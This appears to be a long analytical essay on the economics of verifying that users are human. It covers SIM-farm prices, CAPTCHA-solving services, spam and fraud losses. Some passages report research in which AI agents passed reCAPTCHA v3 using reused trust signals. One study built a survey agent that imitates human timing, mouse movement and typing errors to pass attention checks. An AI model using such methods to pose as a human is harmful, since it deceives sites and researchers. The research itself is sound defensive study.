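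The price of a code also understates the cost of an account, because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. Much of the gap comes from the kind of phone number used. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, but they can hardly tell a physical SIM in a farm from a customer's. If buyers paid the average US price for every code, including those that failed, an account would cost about $1.24 with the worse vendor and 29 cents with the better one. The attack in the table would lose money with the worse vendor and make a good profit with the better one. In the UK it would be profitable even at the lower success rate, because each account would cost about 48 cents.

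Prices vary by platform too. The global average is about 8 cents for Meta, Grindr and Shopify, 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn, 12 cents for Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Anton Dek, who co-led the study, explains that a vendor can use one SIM card on hundreds of platforms, recover its cost on the popular ones and sell verifications for the rest at whatever price they fetch. What an attacker pays to get past a small platform's phone check therefore depends largely on other platforms.

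The team also looked at eight large social media platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. They suggest that influence campaigns need local accounts on messaging apps, where other users can see the phone number, though prices alone cannot show who was buying. A government could easily afford the increase. At the global average price, 10,000 WhatsApp accounts would cost about $11,700 instead of $10,200.

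Britain is now trying to raise attackers' costs by law. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or supply a SIM farm without a legitimate reason (Home Office, *Possession and supply of SIM farms*, 2026). The fine is £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland and unlimited in England and Wales. The ban was in force by 3 November 2026, according to Jackson (2026), *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, who also reports eight arrests. The National Crime Agency's Nick Sharp names the mass creation of fake accounts as one of the main uses of SIM farms, in a press release carried the same day by Baldock (2026), *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms*.

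The Cambridge researchers say the index can track the ban's effects, but no analysis of prices since the ban appears to be public yet. Russia offers a partial precedent. By September 2025, after it had banned third-party account registrations, vendors had stopped selling Russian verifications, but vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries. The UK price also starts so low that the 1,000 fakes would still make a $700 profit if it tripled.

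The earnings of a fake account are harder to estimate, but the prices of fake comments and views give some indication. The index's makers cite a 2022 study in which €10 bought 200 fake comments, or about 5 cents each. At that rate, an account would cover the price of a UK phone number with two comments and a Japanese one with about a hundred. Views earn far less. *Fake engagement* (2026), a price survey by the VPN company Surfshark, found 1,000 views on sale for $1.40, so an account would need to sell about 70 to cover a UK number. A platform that removes most fake accounts after their first comment may therefore deter more of this trade than one that doubles the price of a verification code.

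### What it costs to beat a CAPTCHA

CAPTCHAs are much cheaper to beat than phone codes, because commercial services solve them on demand with software, paid workers or both. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) examined seven of these services and found prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand solutions. At the top price, one solution costs half a cent, a twentieth of the price of a UK phone code. The paper cites an earlier estimate that the whole solving market is worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year.

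Ousat and colleagues then tested the services on websites of their own, protected by four widely used products in seven configurations. Each service made 100 attempts on every configuration it supported, and the product's verification system determined whether each attempt passed. In five of the seven configurations, every service that offered a solution passed every time. Difficult picture puzzles stopped one service in 42% of its attempts but never stopped the other service that offered to solve them.

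The main obstacle was reCAPTCHA v3, which shows no puzzle and instead scores how trustworthy each visitor looks. The services passed it 23% of the time on average. The best passed 63% of the time, and three never did. It was also the most common of the four products, appearing on 67% of the sites that used any of them in a scan of about 350,000 popular sites' landing pages. But prices start at half a cent, so even an attacker who pays for every attempt would spend only about 2 cents per success at the average pass rate.

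A price that small can still deter attackers who need many attempts for each success. Suppose a thief tests stolen passwords, and one in a thousand works. At $5 per thousand solutions, a CAPTCHA on the login page adds $5 to the cost of each account the thief breaks into, which may be more than an account on a small forum is worth. At 10 cents per thousand, it adds 10 cents and probably deters nobody. A fake sign-up needs only one solution, so the CAPTCHA adds at most half a cent per account.

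Ousat and colleagues tested AI agents as their makers supply them and got mixed results. One agent failed all 20 attempts on every check, and another declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing security. Most of the agents that solved puzzles reliably came with specialised solving tools, and only one regularly got past reCAPTCHA v3.

The researchers then gave agents the trust signals of an established user. Four agents that had failed reCAPTCHA v3 in every earlier set-up now each passed in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, failing only when they did not finish the login. In a larger test with four AI models, agents completed between 55% and 99% of logins, depending on the model, and every completed login passed. Some of these models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old, and newer ones would probably complete the form more reliably. The results come from the researchers' own test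 sites and do not extend to every product, since one agent failed a rival check in all its set-ups.

### Paying once and paying every time

An attacker can reuse those signals of trust, so their cost is spread over many attempts. In the experiments, the same trusted identity worked for different agents and on different sites, and reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost to each further attempt. If such an identity costs $50 and lasts for 10,000 attempts, it adds half a cent to each. A solving service, by contrast, charges for every attempt.

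Raising the pass mark would not help much, because the agents already scored as well as real users, and a higher mark would turn those users away too. Ousat and colleagues see a tension that any check without a puzzle will face. Its signals are useful only if ordinary people have them without trying, but an attacker can probably get such signals too.

The difference between paying once and paying repeatedly matters most for fakes that last. Let K be the one-off cost of a fake, r the cost of renewing it each month, e its monthly earnings and t the number of months it survives. The fake makes a profit if:

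et > K + rt

Dividing by t gives e > K/t + r. As the months pass, K/t shrinks towards zero, so a fake eventually becomes profitable if it earns more each month than it costs to renew. A Japanese phone number at $4.93 deters an attacker whose fakes each earn $1 in total. If each earns $1 a month and there is no renewal fee, the number pays for itself in the fifth month, and its price no longer deters the attacker. A renewal fee of just over $1 a month would deter the same attacker permanently.

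*Human Challenge Oracle* formalizes this argument with a scheme in which an account stays active only if someone passes a new short test in every period. Each test belongs to one account and expires within seconds, so nobody can stockpile answers or share them between accounts. An attacker with m people, each able to pass at most τ tests per period, can keep at most mτ fake accounts active. If one worker can pass 20 tests per period, 1,000 fake accounts need 50 workers in every period, and 2,000 need 100.

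The proof assumes that programs rarely pass the tests in time. *Human Challenge Oracle* treats this as a working hypothesis, like the mathematical assumptions behind encryption, and requires only that at least one suitable kind of test exists in each period. The evidence for it is an initial study, and faster AI models make it less likely to hold. If it fails, the attacker still has to pay for every fake in every period, but for computing time instead of wages.

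Requiring puzzles repeatedly raises an attacker's costs, but how much depends on what solving services charge. At $5 per thousand solutions, one puzzle at sign-up costs half a cent per fake account. One puzzle a day costs $1.83 per account over a year, so an attacker who earns $1 per account would lose money. At 10 cents per thousand, the daily puzzle costs under 4 cents a year and the attack is still profitable. In either case, every honest user would have to solve 365 puzzles a year.

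Reuse can also reduce what a service gains by adding checks. Porobov expects the price of forgery for someone who passes three independent checks to be roughly the sum of the prices of forging each one. That holds only if the attacker must pay for each check separately. Two services that both ask for a phone code do not double the attacker's costs, since one SIM card can serve both.

Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust signals to a specific device or account so that an attacker cannot transfer them. An attacker could still buy a device, but would need another for the next fake if the service also limited accounts per device. In Porobov's formula, the cost of the trusted identity would then move from F, which the attacker spreads over all fakes, to c, which the attacker pays for each one.

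## What have spam filters and CAPTCHAs cost, and what did they buy?

Spam filters and CAPTCHAs are both long-running attempts to separate wanted human activity from automation. Email providers have filtered spam, or unsolicited bulk email, for decades, and websites have used CAPTCHAs since the early 2000s. Researchers have tried to estimate the cost of both, including the time each defence takes from the people it protects. Most of the spam figures date from 2012 or earlier, so they reflect the wages, software and criminals of that time. The main CAPTCHA estimate dates from 2025 but relies on a traffic figure from 2010.

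### The price of open email

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, well below the $50 billion that other authors often cited. Spammers and the merchants who advertised through them took in only about $200 million a year worldwide, an estimate based on work by computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for every dollar of revenue it produced. In an earlier draft, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that this ratio was at least 100 times as high as for car pollution and three times as high as for car theft.

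The economist Joshua Gans, who discussed the paper at a conference, explains how the $20 billion breaks down in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*. About $14 billion is the time people spend on spam that gets past the filters, at five seconds per message and $25 an hour. The other $6.5 billion or so is spending on technology, which Gans notes is close to the annual revenue of the security company Symantec. At those rates, $14 billion implies about 1.1 billion unfiltered messages a day. (Gans gives the number as 900,000, which must be a slip, since that many would cost only about $11 million a year.)

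The total depends heavily on the assumption that people take five seconds to deal with a spam message. Gans asked around and concluded that the time was closer to one second, which would cut the cost in time to $2.8 billion and the total to about $9.3 billion. Costs would then still be about 46 times revenue. Justin Rao told Wood (2012), in *The surprising economics of spam*, that people also lose time when a filter puts a real message in the junk folder. Email providers had to buy extra hardware as well. According to a passage of the paper quoted by Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, email needs more than five times the server capacity it would need without spam.

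Rao and Reiley estimate that without filters, people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They warn against taking that number literally, because most people would stop using email long before spam reached that level. Gans concludes that the $8 billion to $20 billion a year is the price of having email that strangers can write to, or about $25 to $64 a year for each American. Nobody in this debate measured what open email is worth, but most people who use it for work or for dealing with companies would probably pay that much. Gans is less sure, and suggests that people might prefer a closed circle of contacts, like the one Facebook was then building.

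Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) treat ordinary commercial spam as a form of advertising and argue that some people want to receive it, since some people buy what it advertises. If they are right, spam filters also block some messages that their recipients would have welcomed. Checks that keep out AI agents will likewise block some agents that are running errands for customers.

### Charging the sender

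Spam exists partly because sending an email costs almost nothing, so reformers have often proposed making senders pay. Laurie and Clayton calculate in their May 2004 slides, *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, that a charge of one cent per email would have come to $91 billion a year, given the roughly 25 billion legitimate emails people sent every day at the time. Much of that money would have been a transfer from senders to whoever collected the fee, so the loss to society would have been smaller, but ordinary users would still have paid several times what spam was costing them.

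The alternative is to make senders spend computing time. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993), presented in 1992, proposed that a sender's computer work out a moderately hard function before the recipient's system accepts the message. In the best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, then runs the result through a function that scrambles it into a string of digits. It keeps changing the arbitrary number until the string starts with enough zeros. Finding such a number takes many attempts, but checking it takes one. Someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice the extra work, while someone who sends ten million would need a lot of computers.

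In a paper corrected in September 2004 to fix an arithmetic error, Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first estimated that an average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

They then consider a spammer who buys computers that each cost about $1 a day to run and who wants $1 a day in profit from each. Spammers were charging about 0.005 cents per message, but they had once charged 0.1 cents and could do so again if spam became scarce. At 0.1 cents, a machine needs to send only 2,000 messages a day to earn its $2. Each puzzle must take about 43 seconds to keep a machine below that number. That limit of 2,000 messages is 33 times what an honest user needs, but spammers would buy machines that solve puzzles about four times as fast, which cuts the margin to only eight times.

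A spammer who hijacks other people's computers pays nothing for them. Suppose spammers control a million machines, and every email requires solving a computational puzzle. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzles must limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle must take 346 seconds. An average honest computer, which sends 60 emails a day, would spend nearly six hours a day on puzzles, and the limit would be only about four times what it sends.

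The margins of eight and four apply to someone who sends an average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most customers (93.5%) sent fewer than 60 emails, but a few sent far more, and the two limits would have stopped 0.62% and 1.56% of customers from sending their usual email. Measured by the hour, the limits would have hindered 5% and 13% of legitimate users, since many people switch on a computer and send their messages in a batch.

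Back objected that a sender should have to solve a puzzle only when writing to someone for the first time. Laurie (2004) replies in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* that the aim was to test whether the puzzles work by themselves, and that schemes like Back's might change the calculation but would add many complications. I think Back is right about the burden on senders, because most people write mostly to people they know. But email systems would need a reliable record of who knows whom, and a spammer who hijacked a computer could write to its owner's contacts without solving any puzzles.

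The calculation applies to human verification with very few changes. Making an action more burdensome works well only if honest people need to do it far less often than attackers do, or can do it far more easily. Laurie and Clayton wanted this gap to be many orders of magnitude but found a factor of eight at best.

Gans proposed a different way to raise spammers' costs. He suggested to Yahoo and Google that they reply to spam automatically, for example by filling in fraudulent forms with false details, so that spammers could not find the few real victims. He was told that US law would treat this as an attack by an American company.

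### Prevention or arrests

Instead of making spam more expensive to send, governments could catch the people who send it. Anderson and colleagues argue in their 2012 study that this would be better value. Their most striking example is a botnet, a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. This one sent a third of all spam in 2010 and earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on preventing spam. (Rao and Reiley's $200 million is much larger because it includes the gross sales of the merchants.)

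Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and $400 million on policing cybercrime. The police figure is rough, since it assumes that the United States does about half the work. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the study, Britain was spending $1 billion a year on protection and cleanup, and $15 million on law enforcement. The researchers recommended spending somewhat less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on finding and punishing offenders. A few gangs were behind many incidents, but inflated statistics had led some police forces to think the problem was too large and scattered to tackle.

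Spammers may have earned only $2.7 million because the filters worked, so that figure does not prove that $1 billion was too much to spend. Rao and Reiley expected 100 times as much spam without filters. The spending was too high if the last dollar spent on filters saved less than an extra dollar spent on arrests would have, but Anderson and colleagues did not estimate that.

There is some evidence that targeting the source of spam can greatly reduce it. In November 2008, McColo, a hosting company whose customers included the operators of many botnets, lost its internet connection. *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) cites reports that global spam fell by as much as 60%. Richard Clayton also found a significant fall when he compared a medium-sized internet provider's incoming mail before and after the shutdown. But some recipients noticed much less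 change than others, and some filtering methods worked less well afterwards.

Seizing infected machines may achieve less than arresting the people who run them. Anderson and colleagues report that criminals charged $130 to infect a thousand American computers, so someone who lost a botnet of a million machines could replace it for about $130,000. But arrests are difficult because many offenders live abroad. Anderson and colleagues blame the persistence of spam partly on Russia's failure to cooperate.

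Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise seven years later, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019). Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a share of all payments, and about half of all property crime was now online. New kinds of computer crime still cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the networks that support online crime cost tens of dollars. In a conference talk, Clayton (2020) rounded these to 10 cents and about $100. The researchers' advice had not changed, and in Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), they complained that most cybercriminals still operated with impunity.

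The case for policing seems strongest where many attackers rely on one supplier. A SIM farm sells phone verification codes for hundreds of platforms, so closing it helps all of them, while a platform that tightens its own check mostly helps itself. Police have much less to raid when an attacker runs AI agents on rented computers and needs no specialist supplier.

### The time people spend on CAPTCHAs

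Spam filters mostly work out of sight, but a CAPTCHA requires a few seconds of effort from every visitor. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues measured that effort in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023). They first inspected 200 of the most popular websites and found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68 of them. They then recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each person solve ten CAPTCHAs. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the rest thought they were testing forms for creating accounts.

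| Type of CAPTCHA | Average time, people | Time, best published bot | Success rate, same bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | Under 1 second | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| hCaptcha pictures | 18–32 seconds | 14.9 seconds | 98% |
| Sliding puzzle piece | 28–30 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 96% |
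| Rotating or choosing objects | 18–42 seconds | No figure | No figure |

People solved the reCAPTCHA pictures correctly 81% of the time, slightly less often than the bot. The bot figures come from other researchers' attacks, some of them years old, and CAPTCHA providers change their products, so the people and bots didn't take the same tests. Still, by 2023 software had matched or beaten people on every type of CAPTCHA for which Searles and colleagues could find a bot figure.

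People who thought they were testing account forms usually took longer to solve CAPTCHAs than people who knew they were testing CAPTCHAs, by as much as 57.5% for one version of the tick box. Solving time also rose by an average of 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 3.6 seconds more than a 30-year-old.

Some people started the study but never finished it, so the researchers ran another, in which 174 of the 574 people who began (30%) gave up. People filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to quit as people asked only to solve CAPTCHAs. A shop could lose a sale each time someone quits.

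I would not apply the 30% to real websites. Every group in the study had to solve CAPTCHAs, so we can't tell how many people would have abandoned ten dull forms without them. Doubling the pay also had odd effects, halving the quitting rate among people filling in forms but raising it by half in the other group. Someone who abandons a task worth a dollar or so might still solve a puzzle to buy a concert ticket.

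A later study, *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2025), used no paid volunteers. The researchers added the tick-box version of reCAPTCHA to a real university service for creating accounts and recovering passwords. Over about 13 months they recorded 9,141 solutions, nearly all from 3,625 identifiable users. The users, mostly students, did not know about the research until it was over. The average solution took 3.53 seconds. The researchers could not see which users got picture puzzles, so they assumed that the slowest 20% had. On that assumption, they estimated that a tick box alone took 1.85 seconds and a picture puzzle about 10.3.

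That 20% comes from Google's own dashboard, and I find it the most informative number in the study. Users had to log in to the campus network before they could reach the form, so the researchers were confident that nearly all of them were people. Google's software still rated one session in five suspicious enough to require a picture puzzle. Only 19 of 9,538 sessions ended in failure, so the puzzles rarely shut anyone out, but people who had already proved who they were still had to solve them.

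### Where 1.2 cents comes from

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimate what reCAPTCHA has cost the world. They assume that people solved 100 million a day from 2009 onwards. The early version, which used distorted text, ran for five years at 9.8 seconds each, and the tick-box version ran for nine years at 3.53 seconds. That makes 512 billion sessions and 819 million hours. At $7.50 an hour, roughly the US federal minimum wage, the time is worth $6.1 billion, or about 1.2 cents per session.

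They call their own economics "amateurish", and several of their assumptions are easy to challenge. The 100 million figure comes from a 2010 Google help page, and they describe it once as daily users and once as CAPTCHAs solved. They think the true number has probably grown since. An error in this figure would change the total but not the cost per session, because it changes the hours and the sessions in the same proportion.

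The cost per session depends on how long a CAPTCHA takes and what an hour is worth:

| Assumption | Seconds per session | Value of an hour | Cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of reCAPTCHA, as in the study | 5.8 | $7.50 | 1.2 cents |
| Tick-box version only | 3.5 | $7.50 | 0.7 cents |
| Tick-box version, Rao and Reiley's wage | 3.5 | $25 | 2.5 cents |
| Slower times from the 2023 study | 9.2 | $7.50 | 1.9 cents |
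| Slower times, Rao and Reiley's wage | 9.2 | $25 | 6.4 cents |

The last two rows use the 2023 averages for people filling in account forms and assume that one session in five includes pictures. A fair range for the tick-box version is therefore about 0.7 to 6 cents, with 1.2 cents near the bottom. The true figure is probably higher than 0.7 cents, because students on a fast campus network solve CAPTCHAs faster than most people. But few people could have spent those three seconds on paid work, which suggests a lower figure.

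These figures leave out people who give up. Suppose one visitor in a hundred leaves because of the CAPTCHA, and each departure costs the visitor and the site a combined $5. That adds 5 cents to the cost of the average session, four times the estimated cost of the time spent solving the CAPTCHA. I made these numbers up, but they show why a controlled experiment measuring how many people quit would be more useful than another study of solving times.

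Some of the effort also produced useful data. Early reCAPTCHAs helped to transcribe blurred text that software could not read, and the picture puzzles labelled images for training AI. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik value the labels at between $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion. If that were right, the labels would be worth more than the $6.1 billion of time people spent, even if CAPTCHAs had stopped no bots, though the people who did the work would not have received the money. But the estimate assumes that each of 250 billion puzzles yielded a label worth the full price Google charges its labelling customers, which seems far too generous.

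Their estimate of $888 billion for the tracking cookies that reCAPTCHA creates is much less plausible. It counts a new cookie for every session, each at a cookie's average lifetime value, although one cookie can last through many sessions. The electricity cost is negligible, because they estimate that sending reCAPTCHA's data used 7.5 million kilowatt-hours over nine years, which would cost about $1 million at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

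### What CAPTCHAs kept out

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that reCAPTCHA "presents no real security" and that websites should stop using it. They cite attacks published by other researchers, including one from 2016 that passed the tick box every time and one from 2020 that solved 85% of the picture puzzles. Neither Irvine study measured how many attacks a CAPTCHA stops on a working website, and the live study could not have, because ordinary bots could not reach its form.

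A published attack shows that a skilled person can beat a test, but many spammers lack the skill or don't think it's worth the effort. The best evidence that CAPTCHAs did some good is that attackers paid to get past them. By 2010, people were solving CAPTCHAs for bots in what Searles and colleagues call "sweatshop-like operations". Attackers would not have paid these workers if the attackers' own software could already get through, or if the accounts behind the CAPTCHAs had been worthless. In 2026, reCAPTCHA v3 still stopped most attempts by the commercial solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested.

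Attackers, though, pay no more than half a cent per puzzle to get through. By the estimates above, an honest visitor loses at least 0.7 cents' worth of time on the same test. This is worse than the margin Laurie and Clayton rejected for email, because each attempt costs the honest person more than it costs the attacker. A CAPTCHA can therefore be worthwhile only if attackers make many more attempts than honest people do, or if each fake does a lot of damage.

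Counting both sides in seconds shows how much this matters. Take a comment form where every visitor spends 3.5 seconds on a CAPTCHA, and where someone needs five seconds to delete each spam comment that gets through:

- With ten bots for every person, the CAPTCHA saves time if it stops more than 7% of them.
- With one bot for every person, it has to stop about 71%.
- With one bot for every hundred people, even a perfect CAPTCHA wastes time. It costs visitors nearly six minutes for each comment it blocks, so it is worth having only if a fake does at least $2.45 of damage, at $25 an hour.

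A CAPTCHA that misses many bots can therefore still be worthwhile on an open comment form that bots flood all day. It could not be worthwhile on the university's form, because almost everyone who reached it was a person who had already logged in. If AI agents cut the share of bots that a CAPTCHA stops from 50% to 5%, the CAPTCHA would also waste more time than it saves on the comment form with ten bots per person, and the owner would do better to remove it and filter the comments instead.

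## How much is lost when software passes as people?

Nobody directly measures the damage that software does by passing as people. Police forces, regulators and banks count fraud of every kind, whether a person or a program committed it. Human verification could not have prevented most of the losses they count, and their totals omit some serious harms, such as a poll full of invented answers.

### What the official figures count

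The largest figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses were $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. The complaints come from both individuals and businesses, and cover stalking and ransomware as well as fraud. The total understates ransomware losses because the FBI normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs.

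Consumers reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025 to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. That was up from just over $12 billion, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress. About half of the 2025 losses went to investment scams. The *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), also from the FTC, warns that these consumer reports are unverified and are not survey results. Its loss totals also leave out anyone who reported losing $1 million or more.

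European figures come from banks and other payment firms rather than from victims. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, put fraud losses at £1.17 billion in 2024. Of that, £722 million was unauthorised, meaning a criminal made the payment, and £451 million was money that customers sent to fraudsters themselves. In a joint report in December 2025, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank counted about €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments across the European Economic Area in 2024, up from about €3.5 billion in 2023. These totals leave out most losses that bank fraud teams never handle, such as the time victims spend sorting out the fraud.

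The two American figures add up to $36.8 billion, but that total counts some victims twice because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC's database. GAO, the watchdog that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the US government has no single estimate of scam losses and no common definition of a scam.

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. These could include people who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product as well as people deceived by a cloned voice. The count also leaves out victims who never realised that AI was involved, and the FBI believes there are many of them.

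### Estimating what people don't report

In FTC-sponsored surveys, only 4.8% of fraud victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about firms. Most of the frauds were small, though, with a median loss of $100 in the 2017 survey.

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) tries to correct for the silence. It draws on a study that matched customer records from nine of the agency's court cases against its database of complaints. Where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0% of victims had complained. Where it was higher, 6.7% had. The FTC applied those rates to the losses reported in 2024:

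- People who lost less than $1,000 each reported $154 million in total. Dividing by 2.0% gives $7.7 billion.
- People who lost $1,000 or more reported $12.6 billion in total. Dividing by 6.7% gives about $188 billion.

That makes $195.9 billion. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, while losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, the total falls to $31.3 billion. The answer changes sixfold depending on one assumption about a group nobody has studied. The low figure is surely too low, since some people who lose their savings tell nobody. The high figure would mean that only about one in fifteen people with losses that large complains, which also seems extreme.

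Campaign groups often publish a single number from within such a range. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion, up 25.8% from 2024. The estimate is about 7.1 times the FBI's total in both years, so it rose by the same percentage as the FBI's total and is not independent evidence that fraud is growing. The federation also says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is 7.1 times the FBI's figure of $893 million. But the FBI has already counted the complaints it labels as AI-related under investment fraud, romance fraud and other categories, so these losses add nothing to the total.

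Surveys of victims avoid the problem of unreported losses, but one wrong answer can badly distort their estimates, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). If one person in a survey of 1,000 reports a $50,000 loss because of a typing error or a lie, scaling the answers up to 200 million adults adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Errors like this don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss.

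Estimates from firms that sell protection deserve even less weight, since few publish enough of their method for anyone to check. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research publisher, forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion a year by 2025, about 500 times the FBI's total and close to a tenth of world output. Deloitte, a consultancy, made a more careful forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year, losses would have been about $21.4 billion in 2025, very close to what the FBI recorded. But the starting figure is nearly the FBI's entire total for 2023, so Deloitte was forecasting losses from all reported online crime, and people who quote the $40 billion as the cost of AI fraud are misreading it.

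### How much of this could a check for humanity stop?

A bank's check that its customer is human would not stop an investor from sending $50,000 to a fake trading platform, because she is a real person making a payment she wants to make. It also would not stop a human thief who types in stolen card details by hand. The check helps directly only where a program opens or operates the account.

The FBI doesn't sort its figures in this way, but its crime types allow a rough attempt:

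| What happened | FBI crime types | Loss in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deceived or threatened victim paid | Investment, business email compromise, tech support, romance, government impersonation, non-payment and non-delivery, employment, real estate, lottery, advance fee, extortion, overpayment, charity | $17.2 billion | 82% |
| Someone misused another person's data, card or account | Personal data breach, card and cheque fraud, phishing, identity theft, SIM swap | $2.0 billion | 10% |
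| Someone broke into an organisation's computers, or infected them | Data breach, ransomware, malware, botnet | $0.5 billion | 2% |
| Unclear | Other, harassment, threats, counterfeits, and about $0.6 billion missing from the FBI's list of types | $1.2 billion | 6% |

Some of these types fit in more than one row. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier, usually ends with an employee sending the money, but sometimes the criminal breaks in and sends it. Moving a few hundred million dollars between rows would not change the overall pattern much.

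Human verification would most naturally target the $2.0 billion, but the FBI does not record how much of it involved programs. There are signs that people did much of the work. Around 4,700 victims of account takeover lost $359.7 million, or about $76,500 each, which is enough to make dealing with a victim personally worth a criminal's time. In its warning about this crime, the FBI describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff.

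The complaints that mention AI show the same pattern. Victims handed over about $736 million of the $893 million lost, while misuse of data, cards and accounts came to only $33 million. Where victims recognised AI, it mostly helped criminals persuade people. Some of the most costly impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert, which leads victims to move their own money to "protect" it (FTC, 2026).

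Human verification could apply to a larger share of fraud losses in the British data than in the FBI's, since unauthorised payments made up 62% of British losses in 2024. The shares differ partly because banks record every small card fraud, while people who complain to the FBI have often lost a lot. Yet the largest part of the British losses, about £400 million, came from remote purchases, in which a thief uses stolen card details online or by phone. Checking that the buyer is human would stop only purchases made by programs. To stop a human thief, a shop needs evidence that the buyer is the cardholder or has the cardholder's permission, which compulsory authentication at the checkout tests.

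If programs caused half of the losses in the FBI's $2.0 billion figure, a check that stopped 80% of that half would prevent $0.8 billion, or about 4% of all reported losses.

Checks can also work earlier, when a scammer creates the profile used to first contact a victim. In the 2025 fiscal year, people reported losing over $2 billion to scammers who reached them through social media, more than through any other contact method, according to the FTC. If platforms could keep out fake profiles, scammers would never reach some of these victims.

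How much verification would reduce scam losses depends on what the platform checks. According to the FBI, organised gangs in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, which took $7.2 billion in 2025, and force victims of human trafficking to do the work. These workers would pass any test that a human is present. A limit of one account per person would hurt the gangs more, because a worker could no longer run dozens of profiles. But the gangs could rent other people's accounts, and a worker who has passed the check can hand the conversation to an AI model. The FBI reports that investment scammers already use AI to produce thousands of different conversations quickly.

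Suppose, generously, that a tenth of the $17.2 billion depends on profiles that a one-per-person limit would rule out, and that the limit prevents 80% of those losses. That saves another $1.4 billion, bringing the total to $2.2 billion, or about 10% of reported losses. Scammers would sometimes switch to phone calls and texts, so the true saving would be smaller.

The sensible budget for human verification depends heavily on which loss estimate is used. Gordon and Loeb's ceiling of 37% of the expected loss has weaknesses, but it shows the scale of the difference. The ceiling would be $7.7 billion a year using the FBI's whole total, about $0.8 billion using the $2.2 billion that verification might save, and $72 billion using the FTC's highest estimate of all American fraud.

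Counting unreported fraud raises total losses but doesn't necessarily change the preventable share. If unreported frauds resemble reported ones, preventable losses in 2024 were a tenth of the FTC's range, or between $3 billion and $20 billion. Unreported frauds probably differ somewhat, though. Small losses go unreported more often, and frauds that take small sums from many victims suit automation better than elaborate ones, so the preventable share of unreported losses may be higher.

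Better forgery tools could also increase the loss. But Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available image models copied the look of identity documents but not the textures that printing methods and security features leave. Underground sellers of fake documents seem to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing. However, Vinogradov judged the images as a forensic expert would, which is a much higher standard than that of a service that glances at a phone photograph. Some news reports describe documents from one underground seller passing checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

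### Surveys that programs answer

Verification may be worth more where nobody steals money, as in online surveys. These surveys pay people to answer questions, and the results are useful only if the answers come from people. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood tested how easily a program could replace human respondents.

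Westwood built an AI agent that reads each page of a survey, answers as an invented person, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It pauses for as long as someone with that person's education might take to read the question. It moves the mouse like a human and types its answers one key at a time, with mistakes and corrections. The agent passed 99.8% of the attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless people and bots.

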